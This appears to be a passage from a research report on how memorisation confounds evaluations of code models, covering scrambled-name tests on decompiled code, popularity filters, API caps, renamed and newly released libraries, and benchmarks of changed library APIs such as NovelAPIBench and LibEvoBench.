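A model that recalls an answer should need less of the input than one that works it out. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) applies this idea to the output of decompilers, which turn compiled programs back into C-like code. Decompilers cannot recover the original variable names, so they use placeholders such as `param_1` and `iVar1`. A language model can then suggest descriptive names, either by analysing the code or by recognising a familiar function.

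Asjad gave Claude Sonnet 5 each function in three forms. The first was the decompiler's output. The second swapped the names consistently, so the code still made sense. The third replaced each occurrence of a name with a random name, so a loop might test one variable and increase another. The memorisation floor is the improvement in naming that remains in this third form.

The test set had 25 textbook functions and 20 that Asjad wrote for the study and kept unpublished, so that no model could have memorised them. The score measured how similar in meaning the suggested names were to the originals. On the new functions, the model scored 0.309, compared with a chance level of 0.237 measured using its suggestions for other functions. Scrambling the names changed the improvement over chance by only 0.001. In twelve comparisons across two models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, removing information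 from the names had no detectable effect. But the experiment could miss effects smaller than 0.056, which is more than a quarter of the range between chance and a good synonym.

The results on new functions suggest that "memorisation floor" is a misleading name. The model could not have memorised these functions, yet the improvement survived scrambling, so its survival is not by itself evidence of memory. Asjad points out that the model may be using the operations, which scrambling doesn't change. For example, it could call a variable `count` because the code keeps adding one to it. A floor would be better evidence of memory if it were clearly higher for published functions than for comparable new ones.

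Asjad's first attempt at scrambling failed because the program renamed variables consistently. A full draft of the paper had already reported the results when a check revealed the mistake by measuring how many pairs of occurrences of the same variable still shared a name. The first program preserved 100% of these matches and the corrected one 28%, about what chance would give. Any test that removes clues from code would benefit from a similar check.

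### Adapting the designs to a single library call

Changing the meaning of an item would need the least adaptation. In the embedding item, a tester could edit the comment and the later code so that the missing table is for segment types, counted by the variable `n_segments`. The correct call would become `nn.Embedding(n_segments, d_model)`. If `max_len` stays in the file for another purpose, a model that writes `nn.Embedding(max_len, d_model)` would be giving the original item's answer.

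The model might be recalling this particular file, or it might have learned that programmers usually create a table for positions after a table for words. To tell these apart, the tester could write new files with the same structure and make the same change to them. If the model gives the old answer just as often on the new files, the likely cause is the general pattern. If it gives the old answer more often on the published file, it has probably memorised something specific to that file.

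The difference-in-differences design is harder to use with popular libraries, because current code models have already trained on a lot of NumPy and PyTorch code. A tester can control whether a model has trained on a particular file, but not whether it has trained on other code that uses the library. With a library released after the model's training, the tester could fine-tune two copies of the model, each on code that uses a different half of the library's functions. Each function would then be familiar to one copy and new to the other, and the tester could compare the copies before and after renaming the functions. None of the studies described here used this design.

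An evaluation that accounts for what a model saw in training would need a different kind of record. `nn.Embedding(max_len, d_model)` has 29 characters without its space, so 70 of the 99 characters in a query would come from the surrounding code. If the tester pads both sides equally, a match may cover only `nn.Embedding(ma` and the 35 characters before it. A familiar call in a new file would therefore usually count as unseen. Counting function names, as Jain and colleagues did for cloud APIs, better indicates whether a model has learned a call, but it cannot show whether the test item was in its training data.

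Scrambling variable names could work if the tester scored only the function's name, since a model cannot choose the right arguments without the original variable names. If, after scrambling, a model wrote `nn.Embedding` more often in published files than in comparable new ones, that would suggest that it recognised the published files.

Of these changes, only renaming functions in a new library removes the advantage of knowing a popular library's signatures. Rewording the comment or renaming the variables does not change the signature of `nn.Embedding`. Shen and colleagues also keep the names of external functions in their standard test, because a short piece of code may not show what those functions do. Testing whether a model can manage without remembered signatures requires changing the library itself, as benchmarks based on renamed copies of pandas and NumPy do.

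## How popularity filters work and what they leave behind

Changing a library takes work. A popularity filter needs only a count of how often programmers use each API. A benchmark builder applies one in four steps:

1. Choose the unit to count: a library, a function or a usage pattern.
2. Choose a corpus and count how often each unit occurs in it.
3. Set a threshold.
4. Drop every item whose unit exceeds the threshold.

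If $u(i)$ is the unit that item $i$ tests, $c$ gives a unit's count in the corpus and $\tau$ is the threshold, then the filter turns a benchmark $B$ into

$$B_\tau = \{\, i \in B : c(u(i)) \le \tau \,\}$$

Whether an item passes a filter can depend on whether the filter measures the popularity of libraries, functions or usage patterns. For the embedding item, the library is PyTorch, the function is `nn.Embedding`, and the usage pattern is creating a table for positions after a table for words. An item that calls a rarely used PyTorch function fails a filter on popular libraries but passes a filter on popular functions.

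### Filters in published benchmarks

*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* kept only Python libraries imported by fewer than 100,000 code files on GitHub. This threshold excludes scikit-learn (1.6 million files), PyTorch (5.5 million) and NumPy (13.8 million). The study took its candidates from two curated lists of well-known libraries, because some popularity suggests decent code and documentation. This also excluded very obscure libraries.

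The table shows the four libraries that the study selected, with Pandas for comparison. Stars are a rough measure of how many GitHub users like a project. The last column is an average over four models.

| Library | Files that import it | GitHub stars | Tasks solved without documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoPandas | 84,500 | 4,700 | 22% |
| Polars | 42,800 | 32,300 | 18% |
| Ivy | 30,500 | 14,000 | 41% |
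| Ibis | 14,800 | 5,600 | 19% |
| Pandas | 5.4 million | | 56% |

Of the four selected libraries, GeoPandas has the most files but the fewest stars. A stricter filter would remove GeoPandas first if it counted files, and Polars first if it counted stars.

*CodeRAG-Bench* (2024) kept only the problems in ODEX, a set of Python problems that covers many libraries, that use the 20 least common libraries. It judged how common a library was by counting its uses within ODEX, so the "least common" libraries include Flask, a popular framework for building websites, and `sqlite3`, a database module that comes with Python.

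GPT-4o scored 44.6% on all of ODEX but only 20.7% on this subset, and the other nine models also scored lower on the subset. However, all the subset scores are multiples of about 3.4 points, which suggests that it has only 29 problems. If so, GPT-4o solved six of them, and its score has a margin of error of about 15 points.

*CodeRAG-Bench* used the subset to check whether strong models gain little from documentation because they have already memorised the common libraries. With the right documentation, GPT-4o's score barely changed on the full set (44.2%) but rose to 27.6% on the subset. The result fits the hypothesis, but the rise probably reflects only two more problems solved.

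Other filters set no numeric threshold. *Contextual API Completion for Unseen Repositories Using LLMs* (2024) describes leaving out "common API calls from well-known libraries", such as those on `Map`, a data type that stores values under keys. Two people applying that description could easily produce different tests.

A builder also needs a rule for items with several calls. Martin and Guo (2022) used one in *Deep API Learning Revisited*, though they filtered in the opposite direction, keeping popular calls instead of excluding them. They trained models to turn task descriptions into sequences of Python API calls. One of the models had a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, so they ranked modules by how often programs call them and accepted the most popular ones until the vocabulary was full. They kept an example only if all its calls went to accepted modules, which cut 27.3 million examples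 to 7.5 million.

Nearly three-quarters of the examples therefore had at least one call to a less popular module, and many of these presumably also had popular calls. Dropping every item with a popular call might leave very few items, but dropping only those whose calls are all popular would keep many popular calls in the test.

### What a 20-point fall can mean

The frequency bands that Jain and colleagues used in CloudAPIBench make it possible to work out what a filter does to a score. Suppose a test draws 80% of its items from the high band, 15% from the medium band and 5% from the low band. Given its rate of valid calls in each band, GPT-4o's score would be

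$$0.80 \times 93.66 + 0.15 \times 78.67 + 0.05 \times 38.58 \approx 88.7$$

A filter with a threshold of 100 occurrences removes the high band, and the score on the remaining items is

$$\frac{0.15 \times 78.67 + 0.05 \times 38.58}{0.20} \approx 68.6$$

It is tempting to conclude that memory had added 20 points to the original score, but the fall also depends on how difficult the two groups of items are. Let $w$ be the share of items removed, $a$ the accuracy on them, $s$ the original score and $s'$ the score on the items that remain. Let $g$ be the accuracy that the model would have on the removed items if it remembered nothing about their APIs. Then

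$$s - s' = w(a - s') = w(a - g) + w(g - s')$$

The first term on the right is the amount that memory added to the original score. The second is positive if the removed items, without memory, would be easier than the remaining items are now, and negative if they would be harder. The table shows how the 20-point fall divides between the two terms for three possible values of $g$.

| Accuracy on removed items without memory | Added by memory | Due to other differences | Total fall |
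|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42.9 points | −22.9 points | 20.0 points |
| 68.6% | 20.0 points | 0 points | 20.0 points |
| 90% | 2.9 points | 17.1 points | 20.0 points |

Memory might have added 3 points or 43, and the filtered score is the same in both cases.

Some of the memorised knowledge is useful. Because CloudAPIBench's prompts were new, GPT-4o was drawing on memorised signatures and common usage, which also help a programmer who works with Amazon's cloud services. In this example, the filter removes knowledge that is a confound only if the claim is about unfamiliar APIs or reasoning from context.

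*Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (2025) provides similar evidence from newly generated programs that were unlikely to be in any model's training data. GPT-4.1 passed 78% of tasks on tensors (arrays of numbers used in machine learning), more than double its pass rate on session-service tasks. The study attributes the gap to greater familiarity with tensor APIs, though the tasks may also differ in difficulty.

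The size of the fall also depends on the mix of items. CloudAPIBench draws only a third of its items from the high band. With that mix, the same filter lowers GPT-4o's score by 13 points, from 66.4% to 53.0%, although the model is unchanged.

A filtered score can also be a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar APIs. In the 80/15/5 test, three-quarters of the items left after filtering come from the medium band, so GPT-4o's filtered score of 68.6% is much closer to its score on moderately common APIs than to its 38.58% on rare ones. Lowering the threshold to ten would remove the medium band, but it would leave only 50 items from a test of 1,000, giving a margin of error of more than 13 points either way.

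### Remembered calls that pass the filter

Catal and colleagues fine-tuned models on new repositories and found that even rare snippets can be memorised. The filter also measures how often an API is used rather than how often a snippet appears. If many projects copied one file that calls an obscure library, a model could have memorised that file, and a benchmark item taken from it would still pass the filter.

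A rare function can also appear in a common pattern. The task in one low-frequency CloudAPIBench item is to get details of network resources, and the answer is `get_network_resources`. The item opens like those for very common functions, and a model that knows how Amazon names its functions can work out the name from the comment alone. This is an inference from the item's form, because Jain and colleagues did not measure how often models succeed this way.

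Counting usage patterns instead of functions might catch some of these cases, though Minkov expected that removing Java methods with boilerplate would only reduce the bias, not eliminate it.

Models can also transfer what they know about a popular library to a rarer one. Ivy has fewer than half as many files as GeoPandas, but models solved Ivy tasks almost twice as often. Its functions mirror those of the popular machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow. In one task, the variables `x` and `y` hold the arrays [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6], the expected output is [5, 7, 9], and the answer is `ivy.add(x, y)`. A programmer who had used only NumPy could guess this answer, because NumPy's `add` function does the same thing.

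The four libraries had different tasks, so Ivy's may have been easier. But *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* also reports that removing code examples from the documentation hurts models less on Ivy than on the other three libraries, and attributes this to the models' familiarity with PyTorch and TensorFlow.

Another weakness is that the counts come from public code, not from the model's own training data. All twelve models tested on CloudAPIBench did better in bands with higher counts, so the counts are good enough to compare large groups of APIs. They are less reliable for individual APIs near the threshold, where the filter keeps an API with 100 occurrences but excludes one with 101.

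### Thresholds that age

Libraries become more familiar to models over time. Researchers have often used TorchDataEval to test models on an unfamiliar library, but that library, TorchData, came out in December 2021, well before the training data of most current models ends. *To See is Not to Master* therefore built new tests on libraries that first appeared in 2024, though these will also become familiar to later models.

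One reason a fixed numerical threshold becomes outdated is that the amount of public code grows. GeoPandas had 84,500 files in early 2025, so growth of about 18% would take it past the limit of 100,000 even if it became no more popular relative to other libraries.

Second, larger models tend to do better on equally rare APIs, as DeepSeekCoder did on CloudAPIBench. IBM's Granite models also improved with size, scoring 17.2%, 28.1% and 32.2% on low-frequency items. The trend is less regular for StarCoder2, whose middle-sized version scored lower than its smallest. A threshold of ten occurrences that makes a test very hard for one model may therefore leave many items that a larger model can answer, whether the larger model remembers more or guesses better.

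A builder could update the counts and lower the threshold for each generation of models. Scores from different years would then come from different tests, which would make progress hard to measure.

### Popular items that models cannot answer

Excluding popular libraries also removes many items that models have not memorised well enough to answer. Without documentation, the four models in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* failed 44% of the Pandas tasks. According to the study, models may have learned the less common functions of a popular library poorly. Dropping Pandas would remove those functions along with the common ones.

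The remaining items are also unlike ordinary programming. A few functions account for a large share of all library calls, so a test without them omits much of the code that programmers write. This is a serious problem if people use the score to choose a coding assistant, but not if the test is meant to measure performance on rare APIs.

### Capping repeats of each API

A cap limits how many items can test the same API, so common APIs stay in the benchmark but cannot dominate it. Suppose a benchmark builder samples 1,000 library calls. One function accounts for 400 of them, another for 200, and the remaining 400 calls all use different functions. A model that can use only the two common functions correctly scores 60%. With a cap of ten items per function, 420 items remain and the model scores 4.8%. With a cap of one, it scores 0.5%. A filter that removed both functions would lower the score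 to zero, but it would remove any evidence that the model can use them.

Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, limited the number of examples per API signature so that functions such as `numpy.array` and `requests.get` would not dominate their data. They describe this limit in two ways, as one example per signature in each file and as one in the whole dataset. Their final sample has 3,000 distinct APIs for Python and 3,000 for Java, taken from code that was not in StarCoder's training set.

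In one test, the models saw the code before a method's name and the arguments after it, and had to supply the name. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reproduced the original name exactly for 85.4% of the Python items and 61.2% of the Java items. With 3,000 different APIs, a few very common functions cannot explain the Python score.

The model may still have memorised many of the APIs, because a cap does not remove common ones. Zhuo, He and colleagues acknowledge that their data emphasises frequently used APIs and that the results may not apply to rare or new ones. This is probably because an API must appear in the collected code to be sampled, and common APIs are more likely to appear there.

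Removing exact duplicates is a related step that also leaves popular APIs in the test. Martin and Guo restricted their Python data to popular modules, then removed duplicates, which reduced 7.5 million examples to 1.7 million. They also examined an older test set that covers Java's standard library. An earlier type of neural network scored 54.71 on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences, when the test set contained duplicates of training examples, and 20.97 when it didn't.

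The library was the same in both versions, so its popularity cannot explain the difference. The duplicated examples may have been easier than the others, but the model had also seen them in training. Removing them eliminates obvious cases of memorisation without excluding a whole library.

### Dropping the items a model already answers

Some researchers drop the items that a model already completes exactly, instead of measuring popularity. Eghbali and Pradel (2024) did this in *De-Hallucinator*, when they tested a tool that looks up a project's own functions and adds their definitions to the prompt. They removed lines with API calls from eleven public Python projects and asked four models to restore them. If a model reproduced the original code exactly without the tool, they dropped the item for that model, because the tool could not have improved the answer and because they wanted to avoid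 possible memorisation. They continued until each model had 110 items, ten from each project.

The table shows the number of items dropped and how often the models got an API call exactly right without the tool on the remaining items. The last column roughly estimates what that rate would have been with the dropped items included, counting every dropped item as correct and assuming one call per item.

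| Model | Items dropped | Share of items tried | Exact calls on the 110 kept | Estimate with dropped items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder (125 million weights) | 18 | 14% | 4.8% | 18% |
| CodeGen (2.7 billion) | 51 | 32% | 7.1% | 37% |
| CodeGen 2.5 (7 billion) | 76 | 41% | 8.3% | 46% |
| StarCoder+ (15.5 billion) | 31 | 22% | 5.7% | 26% |

Scores on the remaining items are above zero because the filter requires the whole completion to match, while the measure covers only the calls. The best and worst models differ by 3.5 points after filtering, compared with probably almost 30 before.

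A model can answer an item exactly through skill or memory, and the filter removes the item either way. The two models in the toy calculation at the start of the report each scored 76%, one mostly from memory and the other mostly by working out the call. If a builder dropped every item that a model answered correctly, each model would score zero. The first model would have worked out 21% of its dropped items, and the second 74%. The filter would also drop the embedding item if a model inferred the answer from the line above, even though programmers would want a model to make that inference.

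Pappu and colleagues handled the same ambiguity in the opposite way. They wanted to measure memorisation, so they removed items that a model could complete without having memorised them. They chose these items by their text, not by whether a model got them right.

The filter can also leave in items that the model partly remembers. One remaining item comes from Black, a popular Python code formatter. The missing line was `sources, cached = filter_cached(cache, sources)`, and CodeGen wrote `sources, cached = filter_cached(sources, cache)`. Only the order of the arguments was wrong, but the filter counts the item as one that the model did not know. CodeGen's answer could be an imperfect memory of Black's source code, although the function's name may also have appeared earlier in the file.

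Each model has its own set of 110 items, so the scores in the table are not a fair comparison between models. Eghbali and Pradel mainly compared each model with and without the tool, which avoids this problem. The tool raised the rate of exact calls by a relative 24% to 61%. The gain would probably be smaller on unfiltered code, because the filter removes every item on which the extra definitions could have turned a fully correct answer into a wrong one.

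*CrossCodeEval* (2023), a benchmark of completions that depend on other files in a project, drops items that a small model, StarCoderBase-1B, completes exactly from the current file alone. This removed less than 10% of the items. The filter was mainly meant to exclude answers that are predictable without the other files, and *CrossCodeEval* describes less exposure to memorised code as a side benefit. All models are tested on the same remaining items, but larger models tend to memorise more than smaller ones, so a larger model may still remember an item that the small model fails.

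### When a filter is enough

A popularity filter takes little effort to apply. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* applied its threshold with only one GitHub search per library, whereas a control model needs a whole training run. A filter also limits the weight of a few famous APIs and can reveal differences between models that those APIs obscure. In the 80/15/5 test, GPT-4o beats StarCoder2-15B by 7.8 points before filtering and by 19.5 points afterwards.

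Models also handle flawed documentation worse when the library is rare. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* introduced errors and omissions into the documentation, and pass rates fell by an average of 11% to 16% on the four less common libraries, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 10% on Pandas. A test on Pandas alone would have made the models look more robust to such flaws than they are.

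A popularity filter is enough if the claim is only about APIs below the threshold, provided the counts are recent and enough items remain for a precise score. For example, GPT-4o writes valid calls to cloud APIs with ten or fewer public occurrences 38.6% of the time, which is useful to know whether it remembers the calls or guesses them. Filtering doesn't show that a model reasons from context, or that it will do as well on a private library, because the model can still rely on memorised snippets, familiar patterns and similar libraries.

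Reporting scores by frequency band, as Jain and colleagues do, keeps every item and still lets readers calculate the filtered score by leaving out the high band. They can't recover the band scores from a filtered score. Readers can also weight the bands to match their own code. A team that expects 50% of its calls to fall in the high band, 30% in the medium and 20% in the low would predict a score of 78.1% for GPT-4o.

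Bands have some of the same weaknesses as filters. Their boundaries are arbitrary, they depend on the same imperfect counts, and they do not show whether a model gets a call within a band right because it memorised the call or because the call is easy. A band also needs up to 385 items for a margin of error of five percentage points either way, and CloudAPIBench's bands have between 150 and 267.

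Even so, reporting scores by frequency band can prevent a serious mistake. When Jain and colleagues tested the effect of unreliable documentation, CodeGemma-7B's score rose from 12.4% to 46.4% on low-frequency APIs and from 52.7% to 56.0% on medium-frequency ones, but fell from 87.8% to 62.0% on high-frequency ones. In the 80/15/5 test, the same documentation would lower the full score from 78.8% to 60.3%, but the score after a popularity filter would rise from 42.6% to 53.6%.

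## Testing on project-specific, renamed and new libraries instead

A model may still know some of the APIs that remain after popular ones are excluded, so some benchmark builders choose APIs that it should not know at all. They use a project's own functions, popular libraries with the names changed, libraries released after the model's training, or functions that changed in a later release.

These designs make recall less useful, but they can also leave out facts that nobody could work out, such as the names of a company's internal functions, which a new employee would have to look up. A low score on unfamiliar APIs is therefore weak evidence about a model's skill unless the prompt contained enough information to find the answer.

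### Functions defined in the same project

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, tested four models on 200 snippets from an internal Huawei project. Half the snippets called outside libraries and half called the project's own functions. The models, versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 to 13 billion weights, are now old. On average, they invented or misused 12.75% of the outside APIs and 85.25% of the project-specific ones.

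Chen and colleagues attribute the low rate for outside libraries to their frequent appearance in training data, and the high rate for the project's own functions to a lack of context. In one public Java project, for example, the class `Reaction` has a method `willReact()`, which reports whether a simulated character will react to something. Asked to complete `reaction.`, CodeLlama-7B wrote `getReact()`, the usual Java name for a method that reads a field called `react`. The prompt did not include the class definition, which was in another file, and a programmer who had not seen it might have made the same guess.

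When Chen and colleagues gave the models a list of valid APIs, the error rate on project-specific calls fell from 85.25% to an average of 44%. Missing information therefore accounts for more than half of the 72.5-point gap between the two kinds of call. The remaining 31 points may reflect a lack of training on these functions. But the two kinds of call come from different snippets, so the project-specific calls may also have been harder.

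Public projects are easier to obtain than Huawei's. *Enhancing Project-Specific Code Completion by Inferring Internal API Information* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProjBench, a benchmark built from the newest large, popular Python and Java projects the team could find. When the missing line is the first in its file to use something from another file, the matching import statement is also removed, because it would reveal the function's name and a programmer writing that line might not have added the import yet.

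One example comes from FramePack, a video-generation project created in April 2025. The code has to join newly generated frames to earlier ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ended in November 2024, wrote a call to PyTorch's `torch.cat`, which puts two arrays end to end. The project uses its own function, `soft_append_bcthw`, which blends the overlapping frames. The model correctly inferred the purpose of the line but used a popular library because it had no information about the project's function.

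In another example, a model invented the function `load_cityscapes_sem_seg`, where the project has `load_cityscapes_semantic`. It completed the line correctly once Deng and colleagues added the real function's details to the prompt. Finding the right details automatically is harder. Their search method raised the exact-match rate across ProjBench and an older benchmark by 5.91 points, a relative gain of 22.72%. This implies a rise from roughly 26% to 32%, so most lines still did not match the original.

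A public project's own functions may also be in the training data. For instance, Detectron2, a public image-recognition library from Meta, also has a function called `load_cityscapes_semantic`, so the project may have copied it. Choosing new projects reduces this risk, but Wu and colleagues found signs of memorised code even in repositories created after the models' reported training cut-offs. A private code base like Huawei's is safer, but outsiders cannot inspect the test items or repeat the test.

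### Popular libraries under new names

A tester can create an unfamiliar library by renaming a familiar one. In *When Language Model Meets Private Library* (2022), Zan, Chen and colleagues started from 101 problems that use pandas, a library for tables of data, and 101 that use NumPy. They changed the library-related keywords by hand, so in the first set `pandas` became `monkey`, `DataFrame` became `KnowledgeFrame` and the method `isin` became `iscontain`. They also reworded the documentation for the renamed functions, and called the new benchmarks MonkeyEval and BeatNumEval.

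Codex, a model with 12 billion weights, solved 18.88% of the pandas problems on the first attempt but only 1.47% of the renamed ones. This drop is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks, because without documentation Codex had no way to learn that `isin` was now `iscontain`. Models also could not guess some of the new names in the TLA+ tasks.

The comparison is fairer if the model gets documentation for the right functions under both sets of names. Zan and colleagues report such a comparison for CodeGen, a model with only 350 million weights. The table shows the share of problems it solved at the first attempt.

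| Library | Without documentation | With documentation for the right functions |
|---|---|---|
| pandas | 14.24% | 11.21% |
| Renamed pandas | 0.95% | 2.14% |
| NumPy | 19.31% | 21.41% |
| Renamed NumPy | 5.15% | 9.47% |

Even with documentation, renaming lowered CodeGen's scores by about 9 points on pandas and 12 on NumPy. Memory of how programmers use the original names probably explains part of the drop. The new names may also be harder to work with, since renaming lowered scores in the TLA+ experiment even for a model that had not been trained on the tasks.

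CodeGen kept a larger share of its score on renamed NumPy than on renamed pandas. Zan and colleagues found that much of the difficulty in the NumPy problems lies in expressions such as `a[:, None]+b*2`. Renaming leaves these expressions unchanged, which may be one reason for the difference.

The structure of pandas code also stays familiar. Suppose `df` is a table of customers and `cities` is a list of cities. In pandas, this line selects the customers who live in one of them:

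`df[df["city"].isin(cities)]`

With the new method name, and the table called `kf`, it becomes:

`kf[kf["city"].iscontain(cities)]`

After renaming, the programmer still takes a column, calls a method with a list as its argument, and uses the resulting true and false values to select rows. A model that has learned pandas needs only the new method name. Renaming removes the advantage of having memorised an API's name but keeps most of the advantage of having memorised its arguments and typical use.

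Zan and colleagues chose this method because it was quick and cheap, and because real private libraries are very hard to obtain. They concede that their substitutes may make the evaluation less fair. Each library also has fewer than 200 APIs, which makes it easier to find the right function in the documentation.

The benchmarks have been public since 2022, so recent models may have learned the new names too. A tester can easily fix this by generating another set of names for every evaluation, but the familiar structure would remain.

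### From TorchData to newer libraries

For a more realistic test, Zan and colleagues wrote 50 problems for TorchData, a PyTorch library for loading data. They treated it as private because it came out after CodeGen's training code, which dated from before October 2021, and they found no code on GitHub that used it. Codex solved 7.16% of the problems without documentation and 25.03% with documentation for the right functions. *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Zan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added 50 harder problems.

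TorchData soon became familiar to some models. In *ExploraCoder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used published information about training cut-offs to separate models that had probably seen the library from those that had not. They tested both groups on 50 problems adapted from GitHub projects, each needing three to eight APIs.

| Model | Probably trained on TorchData | Solved without documentation | Solved with retrieved documentation |
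|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | no | 1.70% | 6.00% |
| GPT-4-0613 | no | 3.50% | 10.09% |
| GPT-4-1106-preview | yes | 7.43% | not reported |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | yes | 5.24% | not reported |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | yes | 3.24% | not reported |

Without documentation, the later version of GPT-4 scored twice as high as the earlier one, but it may also have been better at programming. DeepSeekCoder also beat the earlier GPT-4 with only 6.7 billion parameters, which is stronger evidence of an effect of exposure. But that gap was less than one problem out of 50, so the evidence is weak overall.

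The earlier GPT-4 did better with retrieved documentation than the later one did without it. On 100 harder problems, each needing 8 to 14 APIs, every model scored below 0.2% without documentation. Wang and colleagues then let the models look up functions, try them in small pieces of code and read the results. With this help, the earlier GPT-4 scored 16.49% and the later one 14.62%, so having seen TorchData in training gave no clear advantage on the first attempt.

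For *To See is Not to Master*, published in March 2026, five programmers wrote a benchmark for each of two newer libraries. NdonnxEval has 169 tasks for ndonnx, which builds machine-learning models from array operations, and NumbaEval has 187 for numba-cuda, which runs Python code on graphics processors. The average task needs about five APIs in NdonnxEval and seven in NumbaEval, and comes with nine test cases. The work took more than 150 person-hours, or an average of at least 25 minutes per task.

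The table shows how often four models solved a task at the first attempt, with and without exact documentation for every API they needed.

| Model | ndonnx, without | ndonnx, with | numba-cuda, without | numba-cuda, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 15.9% | 30.4% | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 20.4% | 38.1% | 10.6% | 18.0% |
| LLaMA3.1-70B | 28.0% | 48.6% | 35.9% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.2% | 37.9% | 30.0% | 39.0% |

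Documentation helped every model, but none solved half the tasks. *To See is Not to Master* concludes that the main difficulty is using an API correctly after reading about it. The models tested are well behind current ones, which may use documentation better.

The scores without documentation are surprisingly high for unknown libraries. Some tasks can be solved without the library, and the tests accept those solutions. The libraries also resemble older ones. Numba-cuda became a separate package in 2024, but its GPU functions came from Numba, where they had been public for years. Ndonnx shares the function names `asarray`, `multiply` and `where` with NumPy.

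Such familiarity can also mislead a model. In one ndonnx task, DeepSeek-Coder passed unconverted data to `multiply`, although the documentation in its prompt said that at least one input must be an ndonnx array. In another, it called `where` with only a condition, although the function needs three arguments. NumPy accepts both kinds of call, so the model may have followed usage learned from NumPy instead of the documentation in the prompt, though the study does not test this explanation.

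Practice with the library helped more consistently than documentation. In the study, each of three small models wrote exercises from the documentation and was then trained on those that passed automatic checks. This raised success rates by 13.5 to 31.7 points over the same model without this training, depending on the model, the benchmark and the number of attempts.

### New functions in libraries the model knows

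A new function in an old library is another kind of unfamiliar API. Liu and colleagues built NovelAPIBench from functions that were new or had different parameters in a recent release of each of 21 Python libraries, compared with the library's last release before December 2023. Their program then generated documentation and tasks for these functions. One task uses `pandas.col`, which was added in pandas 3.0. The task describes what the code should do without naming the function.

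Each model's test set contains only tasks that the model failed three times without documentation and that GPT-5-mini could solve with documentation. The set for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B has 1,670 tasks covering 856 APIs. There are also sets for five other models, with up to 32 billion parameters.

This selection guarantees a score near zero without documentation, so the number of tasks removed is more informative. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved only 184 of the 2,329 candidate tasks (7.9%) in any of its three attempts. The 32-billion-weight version solved 10.2% of a slightly smaller pool. In most failures, the 7-billion-weight model did not call the required function, whose name it had not been given, and the scoring rejects a working solution that uses a different one. The low rates therefore do not show that the models are bad at programming.

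With the full documentation, including examples and source code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 71.4% of its tasks. This result is inflated because the second filter removed most of the tasks that a stronger model could not solve. If Qwen had failed all the tasks that filter removed, its success rate would have been about 56%.

The score fell to 51.0% when the model received five passages from an automatic search instead of the right documentation. On 960 tasks where the search found the right API under each of four versions of the documentation, the model still scored 6.4 points lower than with the complete documentation alone. The search may have returned only part of the entry, or the other passages may have distracted the model.

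Liu and colleagues also trained the model on tasks using some of the APIs and tested it on others. Without documentation, its score on the held-out APIs rose only from 0.3% to 2.3%. With documentation, it rose from 71.3% to 82.8%, and a training method that included irrelevant documentation raised it to 85.3%. Training had therefore made the model better at using documentation without teaching it the held-out APIs. A benchmark that supplies documentation measures this ability along with general programming skill.

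Some of the functions may not have been new to the model, because only 70% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's tasks involve APIs that appeared or changed after the model's release in September 2024. Restricting the analysis to those tasks barely changed the main results. For example, the advantage of usage examples over signatures fell from 24.2 to 23.8 points.

### When remembering an API lowers the score

A memorised call can also produce a wrong answer. In one NovelAPIBench task, the code needs a position table for an image model, in PyTorch's format. The function that creates the table used to take two arguments, the table's width and a grid of positions. A later release added an `output_type` argument, which has to be `'pt'` for PyTorch. Without it, the function returns a NumPy array, so a model that has memorised only the old call will write code that looks right but returns the wrong type.

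The earlier formula for a score can include this effect. If only a share $v$ of the remembered answers is still correct, and $m$ and $g$ have the same meaning as before, then

$$s = mv + (1-m)g, \qquad s - g = m(v - g)$$

Memory raises the score if $v$ is greater than $g$ and lowers it if $v$ is smaller. If only a fifth of its remembered answers were still valid, the first model in the toy calculation, with $m = 0.6$ and $g = 0.4$, would fall from 76% to 28%, which is 12 percentage points lower than it would score without using memory.

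*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* had already measured one form of this problem in 2024 by looking at how often models suggest deprecated calls, which a library's developers advise against and may later remove. Many of these calls still run, so a test that only executes the code can miss them. *When LLMs Lag Behind*, from April 2026, studies what happens when a model's older knowledge conflicts with an API's current form.

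Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with such conflicts. Adding the signature to usage examples raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 61.2% to 71.4% for APIs whose parameters had changed, but only from 68.5% to 69.1% for new APIs. An explicit signature may help the model override the version it memorised, but the examples may also have left out the changed parameter.

LibEvoBench, which Cipollone and colleagues built from PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, measures outdated knowledge more directly. It covers 29 library versions and separates stable APIs, which keep the same signature throughout, from evolving ones, which developers added, removed or modified. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3% on stable APIs and 86.1% on evolving ones. Qwen3.5 397B, the largest open model tested, averaged 80.2% and 68.9%.

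When GPT-5.5 wrote out the signatures of PyTorch APIs that had changed, 87.1% of its parameters were correct, 6.3% belonged to a different version of the same API, and 6.5% matched no version on record. About half of its wrong parameters therefore came from another version, which suggests that it had mixed up what it had learned about different versions. When it completed real code, only 1.5% of its parameters came from another version.

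Telling the model which version to use made little difference. GPT-5.5's accuracy on evolving PyTorch APIs went from 89.0% to 90.4%, well within the margin of error, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's stayed at about 77%. Letting models reason before answering also left most of the gap between stable and evolving APIs. For GPT-5.1 on the newest PyTorch release, the gap shrank from 24.8 to 21.7 points.

### Whether memorisation drives LibEvoBench's results

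Cipollone and colleagues argue that memorised test files do not drive these results. Besides the two weak arguments already discussed, they compare completing real GitHub code with two tasks built from documentation. If models had memorised the GitHub files, they should do unusually well on the real code, but the declines are similar on all three tasks.

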